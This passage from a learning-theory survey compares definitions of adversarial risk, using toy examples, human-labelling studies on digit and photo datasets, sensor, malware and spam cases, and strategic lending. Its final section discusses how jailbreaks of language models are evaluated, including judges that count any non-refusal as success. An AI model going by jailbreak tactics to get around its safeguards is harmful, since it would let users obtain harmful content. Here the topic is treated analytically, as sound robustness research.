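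They prove that this removes the conflict with accuracy if the reference classifier is optimal. In that case, every function that minimises ordinary error plus λ times their adversarial risk, for any λ ≥ 0, is also optimal for ordinary accuracy. The reference classifier has the lowest possible error and zero adversarial risk, since it cannot disagree with itself. A less accurate function has a larger sum because its error is higher and its adversarial risk cannot be negative.

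The theorem has three conditions:

- The learner may choose any measurable function. A restricted class may not contain the optimal classifier.
- The learner minimises the true risks, not estimates from a sample.
- The reference classifier is optimal. If the reference is a person who makes avoidable errors, accuracy and agreement with that person pull in different directions, and λ decides between them.

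For the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the error count that is easier to minimise, they also require the more likely label's probability to exceed one half by a fixed margin.

### An accurate classifier can still fail

Applying both definitions to Tsipras's problem shows how much the theorem leaves open. The table uses p = 0.95, η = 0.03 and changes of up to 0.06. In the last column, c is the more probable label.

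| Classifier | Ordinary error | Constant-in-the-ball risk | Label-preserving risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Average of the weak features | 0.13% | 99.9% | 95% |
| Optimal combination of both | 0.05% | above 99% | 0 |

The first feature is the best of the three under constant-in-the-ball risk, and the optimal combination is the best under label-preserving risk. The average is almost as accurate as the optimal combination, but its label-preserving risk is 95 per cent. The attacker shifts the weak features until they point slightly towards the wrong label. The first feature still outweighs them, so the more probable label stays the same, but the average ignores the first feature, so its prediction changes.

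Suggala and colleagues prove similar results for two Gaussian classes with many irrelevant features. Suppose the optimal classifier has an error of 0.13 per cent. A second classifier that also gives a weight of 0.001 to each of a million irrelevant features has an error of only 0.22 per cent. An attacker who changes each irrelevant feature by 0.018 can reverse the second classifier's answer on more than 99 per cent of inputs without changing the true label.

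Unlimited data may not remove such weights. If the irrelevant features are always 0 in the data, they never influence the training loss, and gradient descent leaves their random starting weights unchanged. The resulting classifier is as accurate as possible, but Suggala and colleagues show that its adversarial risk is at least 0.95 with high probability. They conclude that adversarial training is still necessary.

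### When the usual definition causes no conflict

Suggala and colleagues also give a margin condition under which minimising constant-in-the-ball risk still yields an optimal classifier. The condition requires some optimal classifier to be constant on the ball around almost every input, so that its boundary mass is zero.

Without the condition, the conflict returns once the weight λ on the adversarial term is large enough. A constant classifier's adversarial term is zero, so its total is at most 1. If every optimal classifier has a boundary mass of at least b, each has a total of at least λb/2, which is higher than the constant classifier's when λ is above 2/b. An experiment tested this on two squares separated by a gap of width 2, with labels that are right 70 per cent of the time. For changes of up to 1, the trained linear classifier kept the optimal error of 30 per cent. For larger changes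 and a large λ, its error rose.

It is less clear whether real image sets satisfy the condition. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study by Sharif and colleagues, which suggests that CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, violates the condition when pixel changes are larger than researchers usually allow. Suggala and colleagues leave the question open for changes of the usual size.

### Random labels

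When labels are random, the label y that comes with an input need not be the most probable one. Stutz and colleagues count an altered input z as adversarial if y is the most probable label at z but h(z) ≠ y. The optimal classifier always outputs the most probable label, so it has no adversarial inputs under this definition, even if noise gives it an ordinary error of 30 per cent. Adversarial risk defined this way can therefore be lower than the ordinary error, and a learner has to control both.

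The definition makes sense only for inputs that can occur in the data. In one of the data sets of handwritten characters that Stutz and colleagues use, certain background pixels never vary. An image with such a pixel changed has probability zero, so the data distribution does not determine which label is more probable for it. They therefore apply the definition only to changes that keep the image on the data manifold, the set of images that the distribution can produce.

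Stutz and colleagues approximate this set with a separate generative model for each class. The attacker encodes an image with the model for its class, changes each number in the code by up to 0.3, and generates a new image with the same model. The changes are visible and meaningful, such as removing the tail of an 8. How reliably this preserves the label depends on the quality of the generative model, and they acknowledge that some of the generated images are not strictly on the true manifold.

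In their experiments, robustness to these alterations improved with more training data, much as ordinary accuracy did. Robustness to unrestricted pixel changes hardly depended on the amount of data. Training on more data therefore made their networks more accurate without making them easier to attack.

### Never above the other two risks

When a target function exists, an alteration z that succeeds under the label-preserving definition satisfies h(z) ≠ c(x) and c(z) = c(x), so it also satisfies h(z) ≠ c(z). The same z therefore succeeds under the constant-in-the-ball and error-region definitions. The attacker can also leave a mislabelled input alone. Together these facts give

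error ≤ label-preserving risk ≤ min(constant-in-the-ball risk, error-region risk).

The second inequality can be strict. If the target is x₁ ∧ x₃, the hypothesis is x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅, and the attacker can flip one bit, both larger risks are 1/2. The label-preserving risk is 1/4, because the attacker succeeds only on strings with true label 1, by setting the fifth bit to 0.

Under this definition, two hypotheses can both have risk 0 even when the other two definitions disagree completely about them. In the example with three equal bits, the target x₁ has constant-in-the-ball risk 1 and the majority has error-region risk 1, but both have label-preserving risk 0. The target's label-preserving risk is always 0, and no hypothesis has a label-preserving risk below its ordinary error. A constant function therefore never beats the target, whereas it does with parities under constant-in-the-ball risk.

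### Conjunctions become easy for every budget

Under the uniform distribution, the ordinary elimination algorithm learns monotone conjunctions with low label-preserving risk from about as many examples as it needs for accuracy alone, no matter how many bits the attacker can flip. This is a short deduction from the definition, not a theorem from the literature.

The hypothesis h always contains every bit of the target, so it outputs 1 only where the target does. For ρ ≥ 1 there are two cases:

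- If x has label 0, the attacker would have to make h output 1 while the true label stays 0. No such string exists, so the attack fails.
- If x has label 1 and h has a superfluous bit, the attacker sets that bit to 0. The true label stays 1 and h outputs 0, so the attack succeeds.

For a target of |c| bits, the risk is therefore 0 if h = c and 2^(−|c|) otherwise, whatever the budget. If the target is long enough that 2^(−|c|) ≤ ε, any hypothesis has a risk of at most ε, so this case needs no further argument.

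The learner finds shorter targets exactly. By the earlier bound for short targets, 2^(|c|+1)·ln(n/δ) uniform examples are enough for this with probability at least 1 − δ. Since 2^|c| is now below 1/ε, it is sufficient that

m ≥ (2/ε)·ln(n/δ).

For n = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, 153 examples are enough at every budget, whereas under error-region risk 3.8 × 10¹¹ examples are too few for a budget of 20 flips.

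This result depends on elimination's errors all being on one side; accuracy alone would not give it. Suppose the target has 50 bits and the hypothesis consists of eight of them, which is the kind of hypothesis the swapping algorithm is designed to find. Its error is below 0.4 per cent, but an attacker with four flips can set all eight bits to 1 on about 64 per cent of strings, and the target almost always still outputs 0. The label-preserving risk is therefore about 0.64, compared with 2⁻⁵⁰ for any elimination hypothesis that misses the target.

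The uniform distribution also matters. Let the input be two bits that are always equal, so that only 00 and 11 occur, each with probability 1/2, and let the attacker flip one bit. If the target is x₁, a hypothesis with zero risk must output 0 on 01 and 1 on 10. If the target is x₂, it must do the opposite. Both targets give the same labels on every sample, so a learner cannot tell them apart. Any hypothesis has risks for x₁ and x₂ that add up to at least 1, so its risk is at least 1/2 for one of the two targets. There is therefore still no algorithm that learns dictators under every distribution.

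### Errors that go uncounted

The risk is low partly because this definition ignores errors on inputs whose true label the attack has changed. With a target of 20 bits and ten flips, the conjunction of all 100 bits has an error-region risk of about 0.59, like the constant 0 in the earlier comparison. Its label-preserving risk is about one in a million, because almost all the attacks that cause an error also change the true label.

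Label-preserving risk is the right measure only if changes to the true label are harmless, impossible or someone else's responsibility. A classifier with low label-preserving risk may still misclassify altered inputs whose true label has changed. This risk is also as hard to measure as error-region risk, because both depend on the true labels of altered inputs.

### A budget that depends on the input

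A fixed budget can be too large in one part of the input space and too small in another. Chowdhury and Urner's *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples* gives an example with four points in the plane. On the left, (−1, 0.9) has label 0 and (−1, 1.1) has label 1. On the right, (1, 0.9) has label 0 and (1, 2) has label 1. The left pair limits the robustness radius to 0.1. A horizontal boundary at height 1 achieves this radius but passes needlessly close to the lower point on the right.

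Their adaptive loss uses the optimal classifier to set the radius at each input. A hypothesis h fails at x if it misclassifies x or if its prediction changes anywhere in the largest ball around x on which the optimal classifier is constant. Where no data occur, they give the optimal classifier the label of the nearer of the two classes. The optimal classifier is constant on each of these balls by definition, so its adaptive loss equals its ordinary error.

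For monotone conjunctions, the same is true of every hypothesis h that the elimination algorithm can return. h outputs 0 wherever the target does, so it is correct after any label-preserving change to a string with label 0. For a string with label 1, flipping one bit can change the target's output, so the required ball contains only the string itself.

Chowdhury and Urner also show how to choose a fixed radius r. If the optimal classifier has a boundary mass of at most ε at radius r, its constant-in-the-ball risk is within ε of the minimum, and the most robust classifier has an ordinary error within ε of the minimum. The two classifiers also disagree on at most an ε fraction of inputs if labels are deterministic, but they can disagree on half of the inputs if labels are random. For uniform inputs between 0 and 1 with a boundary at 0.5, the boundary mass is 2r, so r = 0.005 gives ε = 0.01.

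If the radius r exceeds the largest safe value even slightly, the most accurate and the most robust classifier can disagree on half of all inputs. This happens on one constructed distribution with deterministic labels and a gap between the classes.

The optimal classifier is unknown in practice, so the learner estimates the local radius from the sample. For each example, it finds the nearest example with a different label and uses half that distance as the radius, so balls around examples with different labels cannot overlap. In the four-point example, the radius is 0.1 for both points on the left and 0.55 for the lower point on the right. The learner draws random points from each ball, gives them the label of its centre, and trains on the enlarged sample.

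For deterministic labels, Chowdhury and Urner prove that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, still reaches any desired accuracy when it trains on this enlarged sample. The theorem bounds only ordinary error, so it shows that the extra points do no lasting harm to accuracy, but not how much they improve robustness. The number of examples needed grows like (3√d/r)^d, where d is the number of features and r is the radius at which the boundary mass falls to ε. For d = 10 and r = 0.1, this factor alone is about 6 × 10¹⁹.

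### Which predictions can a learner guarantee?

Risk is an average over inputs, but a user may want to know whether a particular prediction is right. Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) study learners that attach a guarantee to individual predictions in *Reliable learning in challenging environments*. The learner sees an input z that an attacker may have moved, and outputs a label and a radius. If the original input was closer to z than this radius, the prediction is guaranteed to succeed under the chosen definition. The learner may also decline to give a guarantee.

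The guarantee assumes that the target belongs to a known class. After seeing the sample, the learner can find all functions in the class that fit it. Where they all give z the same label, that label must be the true one. Where two of them disagree, either could be the target, so no learner can guarantee the answer. Balcan and colleagues call the inputs on which they all agree the agreement region, and determine the largest region with a guarantee under each definition:

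- Under label-preserving and error-region risk, it is the whole agreement region, and the radius is infinite. Knowing the true label of z is enough, wherever z came from.
- Under constant-in-the-ball risk, the answer has to match the label of the unknown original. All possible originals must therefore lie in the agreement region and have the same label as z.
- Balcan and colleagues add an attacker with one-sided incentives, such as a loan applicant who alters an application only if the true label is "reject". Success still means matching the original label. If z has true label "reject", the original must have had it too, so the learner can guarantee every such z in the agreement region.

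In the five-bit example, only x₁ ∧ x₃ and x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ are possible targets after the five training examples. The table shows how many of the 32 strings can have a guarantee against one bit flip.

| Definition of success | Strings with a guarantee |
|---|---|
| Label-preserving or error-region | 28 |
| Constant-in-the-ball, attacker alters only inputs with label 0 | 24 |
| Constant-in-the-ball | 8 |

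The two candidates disagree on four strings and agree on the other 28. They both output 0 on 24 of those 28. Only the eight strings whose first and third bits are both 0 have no neighbour with label 1.

These counts cover the altered strings that a learner might see. Balcan and colleagues also measure how many original inputs keep a guarantee after every attack, and on this measure label-preserving and error-region risk can differ. Suppose the target is x₁ ∧ x₃ and the attacker can flip one bit. If the flip must preserve the label, 24 of the 32 strings stay in the agreement region under every attack. That number falls to 16 if the attacker may also change the label.

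The differences are smaller for halfspaces through the origin. Balcan and colleagues assume isotropic log-concave inputs, an attacker with reach 0.05, and a required remaining radius of 0.05. With a large enough sample, at least about 90 per cent of inputs keep their guarantee under label-preserving risk, under error-region risk, and with one-sided incentives, compared with at least about 80 per cent under constant-in-the-ball risk. Label-preserving and error-region risk give the same region here because consistent halfspaces always disagree somewhere close to the true boundary. An attacker who can push an input across the boundary can therefore also stop just short of it, where the halfspaces disagree.

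The learner computes the radius for a halfspace under constant-in-the-ball risk by searching for the point closest to z on which two halfspaces that fit the sample disagree. This is a non-linear optimisation problem, and Balcan and colleagues leave open how to solve the corresponding problem for neural networks efficiently.

### Variants that differ only in measurability

*The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* (Pydi and Jog, 2022) compares several versions of constant-in-the-ball risk that look different but describe the same attacker. It starts from a problem with real-valued inputs, where the usual formula can leave the risk undefined. Probability theory assigns probabilities only to measurable sets of real vectors, and a classifier can have a measurable decision region even though the set of inputs from which an attacker can reach it is not measurable in the same sense.

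The standard measurable sets are the Borel sets, which are built from open sets using countable set operations. Pydi and Jog prove that if the decision region is Borel, every probability distribution has a unique extension that also assigns a probability to the attacker's set. In Euclidean space, they prove the same result for Lebesgue-measurable decision regions, a larger family that includes the Borel sets.

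Other authors avoid the problem by describing the attacker differently. The table lists the main variants for two labels, with the conditions under which Pydi and Jog prove that they equal the usual risk.

| What the attacker does | Equal to the usual risk if |
|---|---|
| Moves inputs by a fixed measurable rule for each label | the decision region is Borel |
| Replaces each label's distribution by one that moves no probability farther than ρ | the decision region is Borel, or Lebesgue-measurable in Euclidean space |
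| Succeeds whenever the infimum of the distances to a wrong answer is at most ρ | the space is Euclidean and both labels' distributions have densities |

An attacker who moves inputs at random lies between the first two rows, so randomness gives no advantage when the decision region is Borel.

The risk in the last row can differ from the usual risk when single points have positive probability. Suppose every input is −0.1 with label 0, the budget is 0.1, and the classifier outputs 1 for numbers above 0 and up to 1, and 0 otherwise. The attacker can reach 0 but no positive number, so the usual risk is 0. The infimum of the distances to a wrong answer equals the budget, so the risk in the last row is 1. If the inputs have a density, such borderline points have probability zero and the two risks are equal.

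On bit strings, every set is measurable and the smallest distance to a wrong answer is always attained, so all these variants are equal. Constant-in-the-ball, error-region and label-preserving risk still differ, because each has its own rule for which label the classifier should output.

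## Which definition matches which attack

The right definition depends on what the attacker gains, whether altering an input can change its true label, and who decides that label. The table matches definitions to six settings. "One-sided" means that the attacker alters inputs only to get one particular label.

| Setting | What the attacker gains | Can the true label change? | What decides the label | Definition that fits |
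|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible image changes | a wrong label on a picture that looks the same | not within a small enough budget | people looking at the picture | label-preserving; the other two that use true labels agree if the budget is safe |
| Corrupted sensor reading | a wrong conclusion about the thing measured | no, the thing stays as it was | its actual state | constant-in-the-ball |
| Malware and spam | a harmful item gets through | yes, but then the attacker gains nothing | what the program does, or the recipient | label-preserving, one-sided |
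| Gaming a rule | an undeserved favourable decision | no | the person's unchanged quality | constant-in-the-ball, one-sided |
| Real improvement | a favourable decision | yes | the person's new quality | error-region, one-sided |
| Language models | an output that should never occur | there are no fixed labels | people, or another model | none directly |

### How far apart image classes lie

An invisible change to a photograph does not change what people see in it. If an attack makes only invisible changes, the boundary mass is zero, so constant-in-the-ball, error-region and label-preserving risk agree. But experimenters rarely check this by asking people to label the altered photographs. Instead, they choose a budget and assume that every change within it preserves the label.

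Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four standard image sets. For each image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They measured distance as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Image set | Usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
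|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. Every remaining distance is at least three times the budget, so the balls around images with different labels do not overlap. A classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class would have a constant-in-the-ball risk of zero on these images. Yang and colleagues conclude that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on such data, and that the conflict Tsipras and colleagues observed comes from current training methods.

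Their measurements support robust realizability but do not show that small changes preserve labels. The altered images between the classes are not in the data sets, so nobody has labelled them. In the earlier example with three equal bits, the inputs 000 and 111 are three flips apart, yet a single flip can change the target's label.

Class distances are also a poor guide to training. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) reports that the best training budget for CIFAR-10 was less than a fifth of the value that class separation suggested. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) notes that an image can be far from every other class and still be closer to one of them than to the other images of its own class. A nearest-neighbour classifier would mislabel such an image.

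### Digits that change while the prediction stays the same

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tried to alter MNIST digits so that people would label them differently. Their program takes a test digit and searches the data for a digit of another class that is close to it after a small rotation or shift. It then makes the test digit more like that neighbour, within the budget. The program altered 100 digits for each type of budget, and one of the researchers altered another 50 by hand.

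Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70 per cent of the people agreed on a new label.

| Largest change to a pixel value | Success rate of the program | Success rate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

These budgets are larger than the 0.1 in Yang's table, but researchers do train digit classifiers against changes of 0.3. Training digits of different classes are at least 0.737 apart, so balls of radius 0.3 around them still do not overlap. The training digits are therefore robustly realizable at 0.3, even though changes of that size altered the human label of about a quarter of the digits.

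Suppose a classifier labels the original digit correctly and keeps its prediction after such an alteration. Then h(z) = h(x) = c(x), but c(z) differs from c(x). Only error-region risk counts this alteration as a successful attack. Tramèr and colleagues call the fault excessive invariance, meaning that the classifier ignores changes that alter the true label.

Training against ordinary attacks made this fault worse. Of the digits that people labelled differently after changes of up to 0.3, an undefended network gave the new label to 33 per cent, while a network trained to withstand changes of that size gave it to none.

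The definitions can give very different risks for the same classifier on real data. For 87 per cent of test digits, one certified classifier provably gives the original's correct label to every image within 0.4 of the original, so its constant-in-the-ball risk on the test set is at most 13 per cent. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it disagreed with people 88 per cent of the time, which suggests an error-region risk of roughly 88 per cent or more. On the 100 digits altered by the program, it agreed with people 63 per cent of the time, or 60 per cent according to the paper's introduction.

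A simplified version of an example by Tramèr and colleagues shows how such a classifier can do well on test data:

- The first feature is +1/2 or −1/2, and its sign is the true label.
- The second feature is +1 or −1 and matches the true label on 99 per cent of the inputs that occur.
- The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.99.

A classifier that uses only the second feature has a constant-in-the-ball risk of 1 per cent, because the attacker cannot reverse that feature's sign. Its error-region risk is 100 per cent, because the attacker can reverse the first feature and with it the true label. The number of bright pixels in an MNIST image is similar to the second feature. It helps to identify an 8 in this tidy data set, but it would be of little use for identifying an 8 in general.

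A better distance is hard to find. An ideal one would always place inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could use it to classify any input by copying the label of its nearest labelled neighbour.

Another possible remedy is to train on altered digits with new labels. Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) tried this in *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, using 500 digits that ten people had labelled. The table shows the share of correct answers, with a budget of 0.3 for ordinary attacks. When the change makes people see a different digit, the correct answer is the new human label.

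| Training | Unaltered digits | Ordinary attacks | Digits with a new human label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Against ordinary attacks | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Against both kinds at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

When Rauter and colleagues retrained the standard network with labels from the program that had made the altered digits, its accuracy on unaltered digits fell to 7.9 per cent, whereas with human labels it was 95.0 per cent. Both groups worked only with MNIST. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026), which studies large changes that leave a network's prediction the same, calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes helps against these large ones.

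### Photographs at the usual budget

The usual budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network at this budget, and it mislabelled 2,629 of 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images. The researchers called an image valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid.

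Constant-in-the-ball risk counts all 2,629 failures, or 26.3 per cent of the test set. Excluding the invalid images lowers this to 19.0 per cent. Label-preserving risk may be higher than that, because another alteration of the same picture could fool the network without changing the correct label.

In 39 per cent of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. Constant-in-the-ball risk counts the network's answer on these images as an error, while error-region risk counts it as correct because it matches what people see. People could not clearly see any class in the other invalid images, so the true label c(z) is in doubt.

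The study probably understates how often changes within 8/255 can alter the label. The attack program searched for changed predictions, and the team inspected only the images on which it succeeded. This would miss any images that became another class while the network's prediction stayed the same, as with the digits. On the other hand, there were only three raters, all from the research team, so the panel was not very independent.

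Two other papers also cast doubt on this budget. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that changes within 8/255 that fooled its classifier often also changed what people saw. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) found that people easily noticed changes of this size, though a person can notice a change and still recognise the object.

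Whether people are fooled also depends on which network the attacker targets. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, altered animal photographs from nine categories and showed people each one for a fifth of a second. They limited the Euclidean length of the change to 30, which averages about 0.08 per pixel value and is ten times the limit in common robust training. Changes designed to fool an ordinary network hardly affected people, but after changes designed to fool a robust network, about 90 per cent of people's answers no longer named the original category. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

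### The reviewer's objection

A conference reviewer of the 2018 paper by Diochnos and colleagues objected that the error-region definition matters only where small changes alter the correct class. These human studies help to answer the objection, although the boundary-mass bound implies that its mathematical part is correct.

The practical part depends on the budget. Experimenters intend their budgets to preserve labels, but the human studies show that some common budgets do not. The reviewer also mentioned only that error-region risk does not penalize a prediction for changing along with the true class. The definition also counts predictions that stay the same when the true class changes, as happened with the altered digits.

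For images, the three definitions that use true labels are interchangeable in two cases:

- The budget is so small that no permitted change alters the label people give.
- The classifier is so fragile that label-preserving attacks succeed on almost every image. Label-preserving risk is never above the other two, so all three are then close to 1. Ordinary networks without defences are often in this position.

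The definitions are not interchangeable for a robust network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where the choice makes a difference of about seven percentage points, or for digits at 0.3 and above. The choice therefore matters more as classifiers become more robust.

The same reviewer also pointed out that when labels are partly random, the best possible classifier has an error-region risk of 0 even though it sometimes errs. This is a limitation for tasks such as lending, where two applicants with the same features may behave differently. Anyone who uses error-region risk for such tasks should also report the ordinary error.

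### A corrupted sensor reading

Suppose an alarm must sound when a cold store exceeds 8 °C, and an attacker can shift the thermometer reading by up to half a degree. The store is at 8.3 °C, but the attacker makes the thermometer read 7.9 °C, and the alarm stays silent. Error-region risk does not count this attack, because silence is correct for a reading of 7.9 °C. But the food is still too warm, so the alarm should match the label of the original reading, as constant-in-the-ball risk requires.

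In this setting it makes sense that the target itself can have a high risk. The rule "sound the alarm above 8 °C" can fail at any true temperature between about 7.5 and 8.5 °C. No other rule can be right throughout that range, because the attacker has destroyed information that the alarm needs. A reading of 8.1 °C could come from a store at 7.8 °C or 8.4 °C. An operator who worries only about missed alarms can lower the threshold to 7.5 °C and accept some false alarms.

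More sensors can restore the lost information. If three sensors report the same fact and the attacker can corrupt only one, they behave like the three equal bits in the earlier example. Their majority always recovers the fact, so constant-in-the-ball risk correctly ranks majority vote above copying the first sensor. Error-region risk ranks copying higher, even when the attacker has corrupted the first sensor.

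### Malware and spam that must keep working

A spammer gains nothing by turning an advertisement into a harmless message, even if the filter lets it through. As Rauter and colleagues note, the early attacks on spam filters left the e-mail readable. A legitimate sender usually has no reason to attack the filter at all. If label 1 means "harmful", the relevant risk is therefore

one-sided label-preserving risk of h = Pr[c(x) = 1, and some z in B(x) has c(z) = 1 and h(z) = 0].

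The one-sided loss of Balcan and colleagues also lets the attacker alter only one class, but it does not require the alteration to preserve the label, so even a perfect detector can have nonzero risk. Suppose a program is harmful exactly when it has features 1 and 3, the attacker can change one feature, and the distribution is uniform. The perfect detector is x₁ ∧ x₃. An attacker can get any harmful program past it by removing feature 1, so its risk under Balcan and colleagues' loss is 1/4. But the altered program is no longer harmful, so the detector's risk under the formula above is 0.

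The learned detector x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ has a risk of 1/4 under both versions, because the attacker can remove feature 5 and keep the program harmful.

If the permitted alterations include only versions that still work, then c(z) = c(x) for every altered harmful item. The three definitions that use true labels then agree on the harmful class, and the constant-in-the-ball version has the advantage of being computable from labelled examples. But the working versions are hard to describe. An analyst can sometimes run an altered program to see what it does, but whether altered spam still works is up to its recipients, who may disagree. False alarms need a separate count, because a detector that flags everything has a one-sided risk of 0.

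The direction of a learning algorithm's errors also matters. If label 1 means "harmful", every superfluous bit that the elimination algorithm leaves in its hypothesis gives the attacker a way to get a harmful input labeled 0. If label 1 means "grant access" and the attacker wants access, superfluous bits don't help, because the attacker can get in only with an input that really satisfies the target.

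### Gaming a rule or meeting it

A loan applicant can raise a credit score by a trick that leaves the risk of default unchanged, or by paying off expensive debt. Attias, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Learning with Improvements*, describe both with one model. The lender publishes a classifier h, and people respond:

- People whom h accepts stay where they are.
- People whom h rejects move to an accepted point if they can reach one, and otherwise stay.
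- If people can reach several accepted points, the model assumes the choice that is worst for the learner.

The classifier's answer has to match the label before the move, c(x), if the move is gaming, and the label after the move, c(z), if it is real improvement. Constant-in-the-ball risk uses the first comparison and error-region risk uses the second, but the people in this model move only to get accepted, not to cause errors.

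The table gives the error for several published thresholds when scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true threshold is 0.60, and people can raise their scores by 0.05.

| Published threshold | Nobody moves | People game the score | People really improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 2% | 7% | 7% |
| 0.60 | 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 0.63 | 3% | 2% | 0 |
| 0.65 | 5% | 0 | 0 |

If people game the score, everyone up to 0.05 below the published threshold gets in, so only a threshold of exactly 0.65 gives zero error. If they really improve, any threshold from 0.60 to 0.65 gives zero error, because qualified people below the threshold can reach it and everyone who reaches it is qualified.

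A learner can exploit this tolerance by setting its threshold at the lowest score among its positive examples. With 60 examples, there is a more than 95 per cent chance that this threshold is at most 0.05 too high, in which case the error is exactly zero. In ordinary learning, no finite sample guarantees zero error for thresholds.

### What becomes learnable when people improve

In ordinary PAC learning, a class is learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Attias and colleagues prove that finite VC dimension is neither necessary nor sufficient for learnability when the people being classified can improve.

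Finite VC dimension is not necessary for learning when people can improve, because improvement can make even a very complex class easy to learn. Suppose everyone can move to any point. The learner takes one positive example and accepts only that point. Everyone else moves there and becomes qualified, so the error is zero. If the sample contains no positive example, the learner rejects everyone. About ln(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If people could move without becoming qualified, accepting any point would let everyone in, and with equal numbers of qualified and unqualified people no classifier could have an error below 1/2.

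The condition is not sufficient either, because improvement can draw people to a mistake that ordinary learning would ignore. Let the inputs be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the qualified points be those from 1/4 to 3/4, except for one secret point b in that range. People in the middle half cannot move, but those in the outer half can move anywhere. A sample almost surely does not reveal b. The learner then has two bad options:

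- If it accepts at most a quarter of the inputs, it rejects at least half of the qualified people. They cannot move, so the error is at least 1/4.
- If it accepts more, it includes an unqualified point with probability at least 1/2. In the worst case everyone in the outer half moves there, and the error is at least 1/2.

The expected error is at least 1/4 in both cases, even though the example's class, unions of two intervals, is easy to learn when nobody moves. Attias and colleagues use a variant of the example to show that a class can be learnable when people game the classifier but not when they improve. A qualified person can become unqualified by moving towards a point that the classifier wrongly accepts, just as a runner who trains for strength can lose endurance.

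Such failures cannot happen when the learner accepts only points that are certainly qualified. This is possible for intersection-closed classes, in which, for any two classifiers, some classifier in the class accepts exactly the inputs that both accept. Monotone conjunctions have this property. For example, x₁ ∧ x₃ ∧ x₅ accepts exactly the inputs that both x₁ ∧ x₃ and x₃ ∧ x₅ accept.

For an intersection-closed class, the learner returns the smallest set in the class that contains all positive examples. Anyone who moves into this set is qualified. Only people who do not move can be misclassified, and those mistakes already count as ordinary errors. Attias and colleagues conclude that every such class of finite VC dimension d is learnable from order (d + log(1/δ))/ε examples, for any distribution and any set of possible moves.

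For monotone conjunctions, this method is the elimination algorithm. With 100 bits, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, its ordinary bound of about 720 examples is therefore enough whatever the attacker's budget. The far larger sample sizes for full error-region risk come from attacks that move an input to a point that the target accepts and the hypothesis rejects, which someone who wants to be accepted has no reason to do.

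Proper learning can fail if a class is not intersection-closed. Attias and colleagues prove this for cases where the input space is finite, every classifier in the class rejects the same point, and the class is still not intersection-closed when that point is left out. They also give an example with a target outside the class, in which some hypothesis has an ordinary error of 0 but every hypothesis has an error of at least 1/2 once people improve. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) restates this result. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) extends the theory to online learning.

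This measure doesn't count the effort people need to meet a strict rule. In the threshold example, a qualified person with a score of 0.61 has to reach 0.63, and the error is still zero. A lender also needs to know whether a higher score reflects a lower risk, and applicants may mix tricks with real improvement. Attias and colleagues cite earlier work that treats separating tricks from improvement as a problem of causal inference. Labelled examples from before people respond to the rule are not enough to tell them apart.

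### Language models

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce harmful content despite its safeguards. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that jailbreaks lack two things that the definitions for classifiers rely on.

Attacks that try to get harmful answers from a language model have no true label to check against, because "harmful" has no formal definition and people can disagree about whether an answer is harmful. Early studies searched the output for certain phrases, and many later ones use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues point out that some of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can also score well without stopping the attacks that the judge misses.

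The other missing element is a meaningful budget, which is a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. In image attacks, researchers keep the altered picture close to the original because replacing a cat with a dog is not an interesting attack. When the attacker wants a harmful answer, there is no original input to stay close to, and the answer is unwanted whatever the prompt was, so researchers usually allow any prompt.

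Prediction-change and constant-in-the-ball risk do not fit this problem, because both compare the model's output with an answer to an original input. Error-region risk comes closest, because it counts outputs that are wrong for the prompt the model received. But if the attacker may use any prompt, B(x) contains every input, and the risk is 1 for any model that fails on at least one prompt, no matter how many others it fails on. To compare such models, researchers need to limit the attacker, for example by number of attempts or computing time, and the result then depends on that limit.

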